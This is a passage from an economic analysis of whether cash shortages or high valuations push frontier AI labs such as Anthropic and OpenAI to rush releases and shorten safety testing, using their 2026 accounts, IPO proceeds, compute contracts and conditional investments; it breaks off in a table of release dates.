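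*Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (Jensen, 2004) describes companies whose managers can no longer deliver the results needed to justify their share price. Rather than admit this and let the price fall, many make acquisitions, gamble on risky projects or falsify their accounts to keep up the appearance of growth. Jensen guesses that the energy company Enron was worth about $30 billion when its market value peaked at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the sound business while defending the inflated valuation. The telecoms company Nortel bought 19 companies for more than $33 billion, paying for many of them with its overvalued shares. After its share price fell by 95%, it wrote off and closed most of these businesses.

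Managers like these apply different valuations to the two sides of the release rule. Suppose they think their lab is worth $300 billion while the market values it at $1,250 billion. By their own estimate, a 1% accident risk threatens $3 billion of real value, while a 1% cost of delay takes $12.5 billion off a price at which they can still sell. Jensen limits the argument to large overvaluations, "say by 100 or 1,000 percent". It isn't clear that any frontier lab is in that position, since another year or two of growth at Anthropic's recent pace could justify even its listing price, and the danger Jensen describes begins when managers themselves stop believing in that growth.

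### Cheap capital

A high share price makes it cheap to raise money, so it also lets a lab do more of everything. Companies that depend on selling shares respond to their price. In *When Does the Market Matter?*, Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) ranked US companies by this dependence, which they estimated from signs such as high debt and little cash. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. OpenAI resembles the most dependent group, while Google resembles the least dependent.

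This doesn't prove that high prices cause excessive investment. In the theory behind the study, a company with overpriced shares sells as many as it can, makes only worthwhile investments and keeps the rest of the money. The harm comes from low prices, which stop companies that depend on selling shares from making good investments. A high valuation would then only remove a limit on the lab. But Baker and colleagues point out that other economists assume a company must do something concrete with the proceeds, such as buying another firm, to justify selling the shares. Labs usually raise money with the stated aim of buying compute, so they may have little freedom to leave it in the bank.

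Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza propose a different link, in which managers invest in whatever investors currently overvalue because doing so raises the share price. This can happen even at a company that has all the cash it needs. *Rational Stock Market Catering* counts their 2009 study among several that found clear support for this behavior, known as catering.

More investment makes a lab less careful if money speeds up capability research more than safety research. Gan assumes an extreme version of this. If a lab quadruples its compute and divides it as before, its capability research goes twice as fast at any given level of capability, but its safety research goes no faster. That is probably too pessimistic, since safety researchers also run experiments that need compute. But more money can't speed up some of their work, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use.

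Extra money could also pay for safety that a poorer lab would skip. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors. More money can make each firm safer when there are few of them, but it intensifies the race when there are many.

### Investors who can wait

A lab's g depends on how its investors interpret a delay. If they see it as a sign of care, or consider only where the lab will stand in ten years, g may be close to zero. A high valuation then discourages risk, as a bank's franchise value does, and the investors are in effect paying the lab to wait. Safe Superintelligence's backers have shown this kind of patience about revenue by funding a lab with no product for sale.

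Investors' patience about revenue may not be enough to make a lab careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that care more about distant profits find restraint easier to sustain. But in Gan's race, perfectly patient investors would lower the cost of a month's delay only from 2.75% to 2.5%, because nearly all of that cost comes from the risk that a rival wins. Investors with equal stakes in all three labs would have much less reason to hurry, since they would own part of whichever lab won. Nvidia, which has backed both Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, is closer to that position than a fund that owns shares in one lab, but it also sells more chips when the labs expand faster.

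## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart?

Both explanations predict hurried releases, so a hurried release doesn't show which one is right. Useful evidence has to come from situations where either the value of cash (λ) or the cost of delay (g) changes while the other stays the same. The table compares the two explanations' predictions in six situations.

| Situation | Cash explanation | Valuation explanation | Can it separate them? |
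|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's runway shortens | The lab hurries | The lab hurries, because it will soon have to sell shares | No, they agree |
| A large funding round closes | The lab slows down and spends more on safety | The lab keeps its pace or speeds up | Yes |
| A rival releases a stronger model | The lab hurries if it is short of cash | The lab hurries however much cash it has | Only at a lab with plenty of cash |
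| The lab becomes profitable | The lab slows down | The lab keeps its pace to protect its growth | Yes |
| The lab has no revenue | The lab has little reason to hurry while its funding lasts | The lab raises capabilities quickly, even with nothing on sale | Yes |
| A rich parent pays | The lab hurries less than independent labs | The lab hurries as much as they do if the parent's investors want it to lead | Only if the parent's share price depends on AI |

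A lab that is running out of money has more reason both to earn revenue and to impress the investors it will soon need, so its risk-taking can't show which pressure matters more. Trout blames both pressures for AI companies' neglect of catastrophic risks.

A large funding round is more useful because it should lower λ at once, but only if the lab was short of cash beforehand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic already had about $131 billion on hand before its IPO. Another $80 billion or so probably lowered its λ very little, so even the cash explanation predicts little change in its behavior. A lab might also rush out a model to impress investors before a round and slow down once they have paid, which would look the same as a lab slowing down because it was no longer short of cash. The valuation explanation would gain support if the lab then sped up again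 while it still had years of cash.

A profit can be too brief to help tell the two explanations apart, because managers who expect it to vanish the next quarter have little reason to relax. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. Anthropic had warned investors that this might happen as compute bills came due, according to Augment's market commentary *Anthropic's S-1*.

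If a lab sells nothing, the evidence has to come from how fast its capabilities grow compared with its safeguards. In Gan's model of the race, which has no customer revenue, labs would cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 0.33% if arriving early no longer helped them win the prize. The size of that drop depends on the racing pace Gan assumed.

One way is to compare labs with and without rich parent companies at the same moment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the same week, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). If Google and Meta cut their tests as short as Anthropic and OpenAI did, a shortage of cash would be a poor explanation for the short tests. But release dates don't show how long each lab tested its model, and the four may simply have been reacting to each other.

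### Revenue and valuation affect each other

A release that brings in revenue usually raises a lab's valuation too, because investors value revenue growth. In May 2026, Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion, or 20.5 times its annualized revenue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If investors applied the same multiple to new revenue, a model that added $1 billion a year would add $20.5 billion to the valuation. Even a manager's honest statement that she released a model early "for the revenue" wouldn't tell the two explanations apart, because she may have wanted the revenue mainly for its effect on the valuation.

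Bad news also affects both revenue and valuation. In September, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, as Landymore reports. It then had to lower its fundraising target and the valuation it sought. If OpenAI now hurried its next model, both explanations would have predicted it.

Causation can also run backwards, from releases to valuations. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and finds that the shares most sensitive to AI use did better than the least sensitive in the days around the releases. The study covers listed companies generally, not just labs, but the same good news should help a lab raise money. So even if highly valued labs release models more often, that would not show that their valuations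 caused the releases.

Compute commitments can turn a bet on a high valuation into revenue pressure years later. Suppose a lab uses its high valuation to sign contracts for $40 billion of compute a year. Two years later its sales disappoint, λ rises, and it cuts its tests short to bring in revenue. Its accounts for that year show a lab short of cash, but it would not have owed the money without the earlier bet on dominance. Anthropic is exposed to this danger because it has to pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). However, about $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or allow it to withdraw, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

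Some early releases may require both causes. Take the earlier example of a lab worth $1,250 billion that can gain two months of revenue at $1 billion a month. Suppose λ is 1.7, g is 1% and the added accident risk (p) is 1.2%. The lab gains $3.4 billion from the revenue and $12.5 billion from avoiding the delay, a total of $15.9 billion, against an expected loss of $15 billion, so it releases early. With plenty of cash, it would gain only $14.5 billion and would wait. It would also wait if investors didn't punish delay. Since removing either pressure prevents the early release, it makes no sense to attribute 20% of the decision to one and 80% to the other.

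Gan's model has the same difficulty separating its two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and each lab's neglect of the danger to others. The contest accounts for 91% of the extra risk from racing if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes the neglect first.

### Labs choose when to raise money

Comparing a lab's behavior before and after a funding round is an obvious test, but the results are harder to interpret because labs choose when to hold a round and prefer moments when investors like what they see. Anthropic (2026) said that submitting a confidential draft of its S-1 in June gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. Rivals also influence the timing. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, analysts thought listing first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI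 offerings at once. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that OpenAI has put off its own IPO to the first half of 2027.

A lab's releases can slow after a funding round for reasons unrelated to cash. Suppose a lab needs nine months to develop each major model. It releases an impressive one in March, raises money in April while investors are excited, and releases the next in December. Someone who looked only at the months around the round would see a release followed by a long gap, which fits the cash explanation even though the lab kept to its usual schedule.

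The size of a round also partly reflects the lab's prospects. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. Strong demand let it sell more shares at a higher price and raise about $20 billion more, according to Krudy's figures. If Anthropic now expands faster, the cause may be the extra money or the good prospects that attracted the investors.

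### Other reasons to hurry or wait

Founders may hurry because they believe the world is better off if they lead. A lab run on that belief would race whether it was rich or poor, and might tell investors the same things as a lab that cared only about its share price. Either lab could make the claim that Mowshowitz reads in Anthropic's S-1, that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that improves AI, and will slow down only if the whole industry does. The founders' majority of votes on most stockholder matters comes from a special share with no economic rights, according to the S-1, so a falling share price wouldn't cost them those votes. If the lab hurried despite that protection, this would be some evidence for belief, though the founders also own ordinary shares.

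Engineers may want to ship what they have built because they enjoy seeing people use it or because a successful launch helps their careers. These motives would also lead them to rush out free research tools that neither earn money nor interest investors. They are not fully separate from the valuation, however, because staff who own shares gain when it rises and may work less hard or leave once they can sell.

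National rivalry can push American and Chinese labs to hurry, but a foreign release can also affect customers and investors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares market reactions to two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1's low reported costs in January 2025 led investors to expect less demand for computing infrastructure, and shares in chip and data center companies fell sharply. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 at prices close to those of other frontier models, mainly affected rival Chinese labs. A better test of national rivalry would compare a lab's response to equally strong models from a foreign and a domestic competitor. If both competitors took the same number of customers and worried investors equally, a stronger response to the foreign one would point to national rivalry.

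Scarce computing capacity has the opposite effect and can make a lab look careful. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) suggests that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that if data centers come online late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute. It might therefore hold back a finished model because it can't serve it. New funding wouldn't immediately help if the chips or power weren't available, so a lab might not speed up after a funding round even if money does affect its pace.

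Government pressure can slow several labs at once. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler thought that the frontier labs had almost paused while the White House planned to vet their models before wide release. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February but still hadn't released it. He blamed politics, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. He added that the labs were still using their newest models internally to develop the next ones, so slower releases didn't necessarily mean slower progress.

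### The ideal test

The cleanest test of the cash explanation would be a lottery that gave several labs, say, $30 billion each without taking shares in return, and gave the others nothing. Because the winners would be picked at random, winning would not be evidence about a lab's technology or prospects. If the winners then tested their models for longer than the losers, the extra cash would be the likely reason.

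Testing the valuation explanation requires a different lottery, one that changes how severely investors punish a delay. A lottery that only raised a lab's share price wouldn't work, because a higher valuation makes the lab more careful when p is greater than g.

Even the cash lottery could miss a real effect. In the example above, lowering λ from 1.7 to 1 changes the lab's decision only if p is between 1.16% and 1.27%, so most labs might carry on as before, even though a truly desperate one would have slowed down. The labs that lose the lottery would also be a poor comparison group, because they compete with the winners. In Gan's model, when one lab shows restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of each lab's value, and speed up if the prize is small.

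Economists have studied events in other industries that resemble such a lottery. Oil prices briefly jumped at the start of the Persian Gulf crisis, which gave oil producers unexpected cash without improving their investment opportunities. *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow* (Harford and Haushalter, 1998) finds that most of these producers expanded. Some of the differences between firms fit the theory that outside money had been too expensive, and others fit the theory that managers spend spare cash in their own interests. Neither theory explained the evidence better, even though the price jump was close to an ideal test.

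Studies of the 1986 fall in oil prices suggest a way to test the two explanations on labs owned by rich companies. Lamont (1997) finds in *Cash Flow and Investment* that oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses, mainly those the rest of the company had been subsidizing. Schnure (1997) objects in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* that most of these companies had plenty of cash and few behaved as if they were short of it. A similar study could look at Google's AI lab after a fall in advertising revenue. But AI chatbots compete with search engines, so the fall might itself carry information about AI's prospects.

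A tax on profits that companies keep instead of paying out to shareholders can reveal which companies are short of cash. The United States had such a tax in the 1930s. *Internal Finance and Investment* reports that almost a quarter of 273 manufacturers still kept more than 40% of their earnings, which suggests that they valued each dollar kept in the company at well over a dollar. Their investment also rose and fell with their cash flow. Similarly, a lab that accepts very expensive funding reveals a high λ, but the high price may also mean that investors doubt its prospects.

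Companies choose when to raise money, but researchers can use stock market swings to get around this problem. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one but withdrew. Companies were much more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq fell soon after they filed, and the fall usually had little to do with the company itself. According to a summary by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2013), patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited a company's patents, fell by about 40% in the five years after listing but did not fall at the companies that stayed private.

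In his 2011 draft, Bernstein compares a "financing" view, in which new money helps innovation, with an "incentives" view, in which market pressure leads managers to choose more conventional projects. The results favor the second, which gives some support to the idea that investors can change what a company works on even while they make it richer. But the results are based on patent citations, which don't measure safety. The method would also work badly for a frontier lab, because news about AI now moves the Nasdaq, and a fall in the index after a lab files to go public could reflect a change in the lab's own prospects.

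Forced selling comes closer to a pure valuation shock. When a mutual fund's customers withdraw money, the fund has to sell shares, which can lower their price for reasons unrelated to the companies. socialscience.international's *Do Stock Prices Affect Corporate Investment?* reports that those companies then cut investment. Baker and colleagues instead look at share returns over the following three years, on the theory that overpriced shares will do badly later. Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026, so that method could not produce a result for it until late 2029.

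OpenAI's unfinished round is the nearest thing to a funding shock at a frontier lab in late 2026. Some of the causes were outside the company, as Landymore reports that AI shares were falling generally and that investors feared stricter regulation after the midterm elections. But investors also objected to OpenAI's cash burn and opaque finances, and Anthropic raised a record sum in the same market. Fear of regulation could also persuade a lab to test its models for longer, whatever its finances.

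## Where does the labs' money come from, and how long will it last?

OpenAI's unfinished funding round is useful evidence only if the company needs the money. Its accounts should show whether it does, and Anthropic's are a good comparison. Anthropic's accounts are public, but most of OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it tells investors, and it doesn't publish how much cash it has.

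### Anthropic's accounts

Operating losses made up only $693 million of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. The rising value of its convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion, as Nolan reports, and other items outside its daily operations made up the remaining $7.6 billion. The noteholders' gain comes from other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company.

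Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in those six months. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash on revenue of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its spending on equipment and other long-term assets at only $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo quotes the amended filing, which attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, so the loss overstates the quarter's effect on Anthropic's bank balance. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

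This income depends on relatively few buyers and partners. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. Nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell compute to Anthropic and compete with it for users. A dispute with one of these three companies could quickly turn positive cash flow negative.

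Three figures for Anthropic's cash circulated before the IPO. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, from a filing with accounts through June. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand. Nolan gives $146.6 billion at the end of September, but that includes money Anthropic could borrow through a credit line. The lowest figure is the safest starting point for estimating how long the money will last.

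### How much the Anthropic IPO raised

Reports of the sum range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion because they count different things. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, the value of the 980 million shares in the basic offering. The banks that managed the sale also exercised their full option to buy 147 million more. The table traces the money raised, using the share counts that Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed.

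| Part of the sale | Shares (millions) | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offering | 980 | 81.3 |
| Banks' option | 147 | 12.2 |
| Whole IPO | 1,127 | 93.5 |
| Sold by existing shareholders, who kept the money | 24 | 2.0 |
| Sold by Anthropic in the IPO | 1,103 | 91.6 |
| Sold by Anthropic to seven business partners | 313 | 26.0 |
| Total sold by Anthropic | 1,417 | 117.6 |

Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received $2.0 billion. Together these make up the $119.5 billion Anthropic announced, allowing for rounding.

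Anthropic received about $23 billion more from its public offering, including the banks' option to buy extra shares, than it would have at the middle of the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. It already had $122 billion in cash, so the offering left it with roughly $240 billion.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, a gap of $21 billion. The gap has since grown, even though sales have risen quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period.

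The Financial Times reported a third-quarter loss of $13.5 billion for OpenAI, which is the $10.9 billion loss plus staff pay in shares. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts that pay at $2.6 billion. The $10.9 billion figure is the better guide to how much cash the company lost.

OpenAI lost about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Its losses are shrinking relative to its revenue but still growing in total. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

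OpenAI's adjusted operating loss is close to its cash burn. At the third quarter's rate, the adjusted loss would be $43.6 billion a year, while OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It reportedly forecasts a total burn of nearly $280 billion by 2030. If that total starts in 2026 and comes from the same plan as the yearly figures, OpenAI expects to burn about $195 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $65 billion a year. The forecast depends on OpenAI's assumptions about sales and compute prices, and its first forecast of the 2026 burn was far too low.

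OpenAI's enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, according to its president, Greg Brockman. The company also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". Landymore treats this as a broken promise. The advertisements are weak evidence of a cash emergency, because OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in the same month. By August, it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of its current annualized revenue.

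### OpenAI's fundraising in 2026

OpenAI's February round consisted of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. It valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to GeekWire.

OpenAI's autumn funding round went less well. By late October, the company had cut the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion but still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). It later lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion.

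Reports differ on how much of the money has arrived. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated CNBC's figure of $15 billion. At the start of December, the Financial Times still put the sum at about $11 billion, according to Faisal. The higher figure may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid, though this is a guess. The calculations below use $11 billion.

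Dina's sources described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, which suggests that OpenAI didn't urgently need it. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although a company with enough cash might also push investors hard, because visibly failing to fill the round would hurt its valuation before the IPO.

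The reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion was less than OpenAI had hoped for, but still roughly 50% higher than in February. Investors were willing to pay much more per share than at the start of the year, but OpenAI had trouble finding enough of them.

### How much do customers pay?

The share of a lab's spending that customers cover is a better measure of its dependence on investors than the size of its funding rounds. Revenue minus the adjusted operating result gives a lab's spending, excluding staff pay in shares and, for Anthropic, the donation charges. In the third quarter, for example, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent $20.9 billion, of which customers covered 48%.

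| Lab and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending ($ billion) | Covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13 | 34 | 38% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 16.8 | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 20.9 | 48% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 123% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 14.4 | 118% |

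The 2025 figure for OpenAI may include pay in shares, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. The quarterly figures also leave out equipment purchases. Even so, Anthropic's customers have paid for all of its running costs since spring 2026, while OpenAI has to cover about half of its own with money from investors, lenders or savings.

Most of the money Anthropic takes in during 2026 will probably have come from investors. It raised at least $65 billion in May and $117.6 billion in November, for a total of at least $182.6 billion. If its fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, customers will have paid it about $50 billion over the year, or about 22% of the roughly $233 billion from both sources.

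OpenAI raised about $121 billion in 2026, if Nvidia and SoftBank paid in full. Its revenue for the year should be about $35 billion, assuming $6 billion in the first quarter and $12.5 billion in the fourth (an annualized rate of $50 billion). Customers would therefore provide about 22% of the combined $156 billion.

Both labs thus got more than three-quarters of their new money from investors. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it raised before its IPO. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 alone, more than a third of what it raised that year.

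### How long the cash would last

Anthropic burned no cash in the first half of the year, so its runway would be unlimited if that continued. But it has $70 billion of commitments due within twelve months. A deliberately harsh test is to assume that it spends this sum every year on top of everything it already spends, and that its revenue stops growing.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic has revenue of $68 billion a year and keeps 15%, or about $10 billion, before stock compensation and donation charges. Spending another $70 billion a year would turn this into a burn of $60 billion a year, and its $240 billion would last four years. If revenue also fell by half and Anthropic cut no costs, it would burn $94 billion a year and run out of money in about two and a half years.

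Both results are probably too pessimistic about the first year, since some of the $70 billion will replace compute that Anthropic already pays for. Later bills could be larger, however. The test also leaves out money that Anthropic could borrow or raise by selling more shares.

OpenAI's cash balance is missing, so this estimate of its runway assumes it began 2026 with nothing in the bank. OpenAI then received $50 billion from Amazon and $11 billion in the autumn round, and burned $45 billion. It is uncertain how much of the $60 billion from Nvidia and SoftBank has arrived, so the table shows three possibilities, each with a burn of $40 billion in 2027 and $65 billion in 2028.

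| Amount paid by Nvidia and SoftBank | Cash at the end of 2026 | Runway from then | Runway if the autumn round reaches $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16 billion | 5 months | 8 months |
| $30 billion | $46 billion | 13 months | 15 months |
| $60 billion | $76 billion | 19 months | 20 months |

In the last row, for example, the $76 billion covers the $40 billion burn in 2027 and leaves $36 billion, which lasts about seven months at the 2028 burn rate. OpenAI had some cash at the start of the year, so its true runway should be longer than the matching row shows. Each $10 billion of opening cash would add about three months at the 2027 rate or two months at the 2028 rate.

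Filling the remaining $9 billion of the autumn round would fund OpenAI for only another one to three months. Whether it can complete an IPO in the first half of 2027 matters much more. By the shortest estimate of how long its cash will last, it would run out in May, when it still plans to be listing, but by the longest it could postpone the IPO by a year.

OpenAI therefore doesn't look desperate, but it will have to raise money again fairly soon. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it could cover its 2027 cash burn by selling 3.2% of the company, if enough investors will buy. The value of cash (λ) should be somewhat higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where it must be very close to 1 after the IPO. If a shortage of cash makes labs hurry, OpenAI should have become hastier than Anthropic by late 2026.

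### Money with conditions attached

An investor can also influence a lab by promising money that it will pay only after a certain event. Amazon, for example, agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March 2026 and, according to its announcement, another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire searched the securities filings for those conditions.

| Condition for the $35 billion | What it rewards |
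|---|---|
| OpenAI moves toward an IPO | Convincing public investors that the company is worth buying |
| OpenAI reaches a milestone that the public filing leaves out | Unknown: growth in sales, use of compute or a new capability would each be possible |
| The two companies' collaboration agreement remains in force | Continuing to develop products with Amazon |
| The events above happen by the end of 2028 | Speed |

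Either of the first two events would have obliged Amazon to buy all its remaining shares. The third, ending the collaboration, would have cancelled that obligation. Amazon could also choose to buy the shares early.

The IPO condition gave OpenAI a reason to care about its valuation apart from its owners' wealth. The $35 billion would last about nine months at a burn rate of $45 billion a year. A lab that expected to need this money would have to impress stock market investors to get it, so the contract combines the revenue and valuation explanations for risk-taking.

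Some journalists guessed that the hidden milestone was the creation of AGI. Altman replied, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His answer doesn't quite rule this out, because a deal could continue after AGI and still include a payment triggered by it. If the milestone did concern capabilities, the contract would have directly rewarded faster development. None of the conditions GeekWire describes reward longer testing, but one of the most important terms is secret.

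Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion in July, and did not disclose why. An IPO can't have forced the payments, because OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI had sent regulators a confidential draft S-1 by early June, according to AllMind, but GeekWire reads the contract as setting Amazon's deadline only after a public filing. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a later Amazon filing that refers to a completed listing, which hadn't happened either.

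Reaching a milestone would have given Amazon five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The two payments fit that deadline only if OpenAI reached the milestone in the last days of June, or if the companies had changed the terms. Amazon may well have bought at least some of the shares voluntarily. The contract set the number of shares and the total price in February, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new investment. By September, OpenAI was asking other investors to value it at $1.4 trillion or more. If Amazon expected this rise, it had a clear reason to buy at the February price.

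Because the price is fixed, conditional money of this kind gives a lab the strongest incentive to meet the conditions when the lab is already in trouble. While the valuation is rising, OpenAI's owners lose little by missing the conditions, because they can sell the shares to someone else for more. If the valuation had fallen to, say, $400 billion, OpenAI would have been very eager to meet a condition, because Amazon would then still have had to pay February's higher price.

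Anthropic appears to have a similar source of funds in reserve. AllMind's preview of Anthropic's IPO, citing Amazon's July filing, lists $15.0 billion remaining on a facility that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November IPO counts as one, it expires in May 2029. That deadline would give Anthropic a reason to draw the money by then, but it doesn't in itself reward an early release.

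Seven of Anthropic's business partners bought $26 billion of its stock: Google, Microsoft, TSMC and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia. Their shares carry almost no voting rights, so they can't outvote anyone who wants to slow down. But they all profit from demand for chips or data centers, so they gain from Anthropic's expansion as suppliers as well as shareholders.

### How a compute contract turns a bet into a bill

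Anthropic's amended filing puts its commitments at $895.4 billion. Rijo explains that the October version left the total blank, so readers had to work it out from the individual deals. Tully added up seven contracts and got $630 billion, while Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. The amendment also includes contracts signed after September, but these account for only part of the increase over those estimates. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

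Anthropic must pay most of these bills even if it doesn't need the capacity. Tully calculates that it couldn't cancel $441 billion of the $630 billion, or 70%. AdValorem later put the amount it must pay at about $682 billion, or 76% of a larger total.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI shows how an investment can commit a lab to future spending. Amazon paid $50 billion for shares because it expected them to become more valuable. On the day Amazon agreed to invest, OpenAI promised to buy $100 billion of cloud services from Amazon over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion agreement. Spread evenly, the new purchases would cost $12.5 billion a year.

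Amazon's investment would cover those purchases for the first four years. From the fifth year, OpenAI would need another $12.5 billion a year from customers or new investors. If OpenAI is dominant by then, payments from customers using the capacity will easily cover the bill. If it isn't, Amazon's stake in OpenAI will be worth less, but OpenAI will still owe the money.

OpenAI has also promised to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. At their original size, its agreements with these two suppliers total $388 billion, nearly eight times OpenAI's annualized revenue. GeekWire reports that Microsoft got this promise in 2025, when it gave up its right to be OpenAI's first choice for new compute and let OpenAI develop products with other companies. OpenAI therefore accepted a fixed bill partly in return for more freedom to expand.

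A lab can offset the cost of these contracts by selling what it produces with the compute. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. After the first $70 billion, it has about $825 billion left to pay over roughly two decades. Spread evenly over 19 years, this is $43 billion a year, and Anthropic would need yearly revenue of $90 billion to keep earning $2.08 per dollar. Over ten years, it is $83 billion a year, and Anthropic would need $172 billion.

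Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so it needs growth in both cases, though at far less than its recent pace. If revenue stayed at $68 billion and the bills came due within ten years, compute alone would cost $15 billion a year more than customers paid. The IPO money could cover that gap for a long time, but Anthropic would also have to pay salaries and all its other expenses.

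The pressure may be hard to see at first in the most commonly reported figures. Anthropic has started buying chips and equipping data centers itself, and Tully notes that such equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's cost. Cash flow from operations excludes these purchases, and Anthropic's tiny equipment spending in the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to how much cash it will use later.

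A lab could avoid long commitments by renting compute for short periods, but it would pay more per unit. Suppose a five-year contract costs $10 billion a year and short-term rental of the same capacity costs $15 billion a year. If demand lasts all five years, the contract saves the lab $25 billion. If demand disappears after two years, short-term rental would cost the lab $30 billion in total, while the contract would cost $50 billion, including $30 billion due after its customers have left.

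## Do release dates follow the need for money?

OpenAI depended on outside money in 2026 far more than Anthropic did, and Google hardly depended on it at all. If a shortage of cash determines release dates, OpenAI should launch models most often, and its launches should cluster just before it asks investors for money. Outsiders can check both predictions because release dates are public.

### Nineteen launches in thirteen months

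The table covers the 400 days from 1 November 2025 to 5 December 2026. It includes each model that was the strongest OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had yet offered to ordinary customers, for general work or for coding. A funding event here means a deal for at least $10 billion of new money or a step toward an IPO.

| Date | Model | Lab's nearest funding event | Nearest rival launch | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
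| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | $110 billion round, about 15 weeks later | Gemini 3 Pro, 6 days later | Rival |
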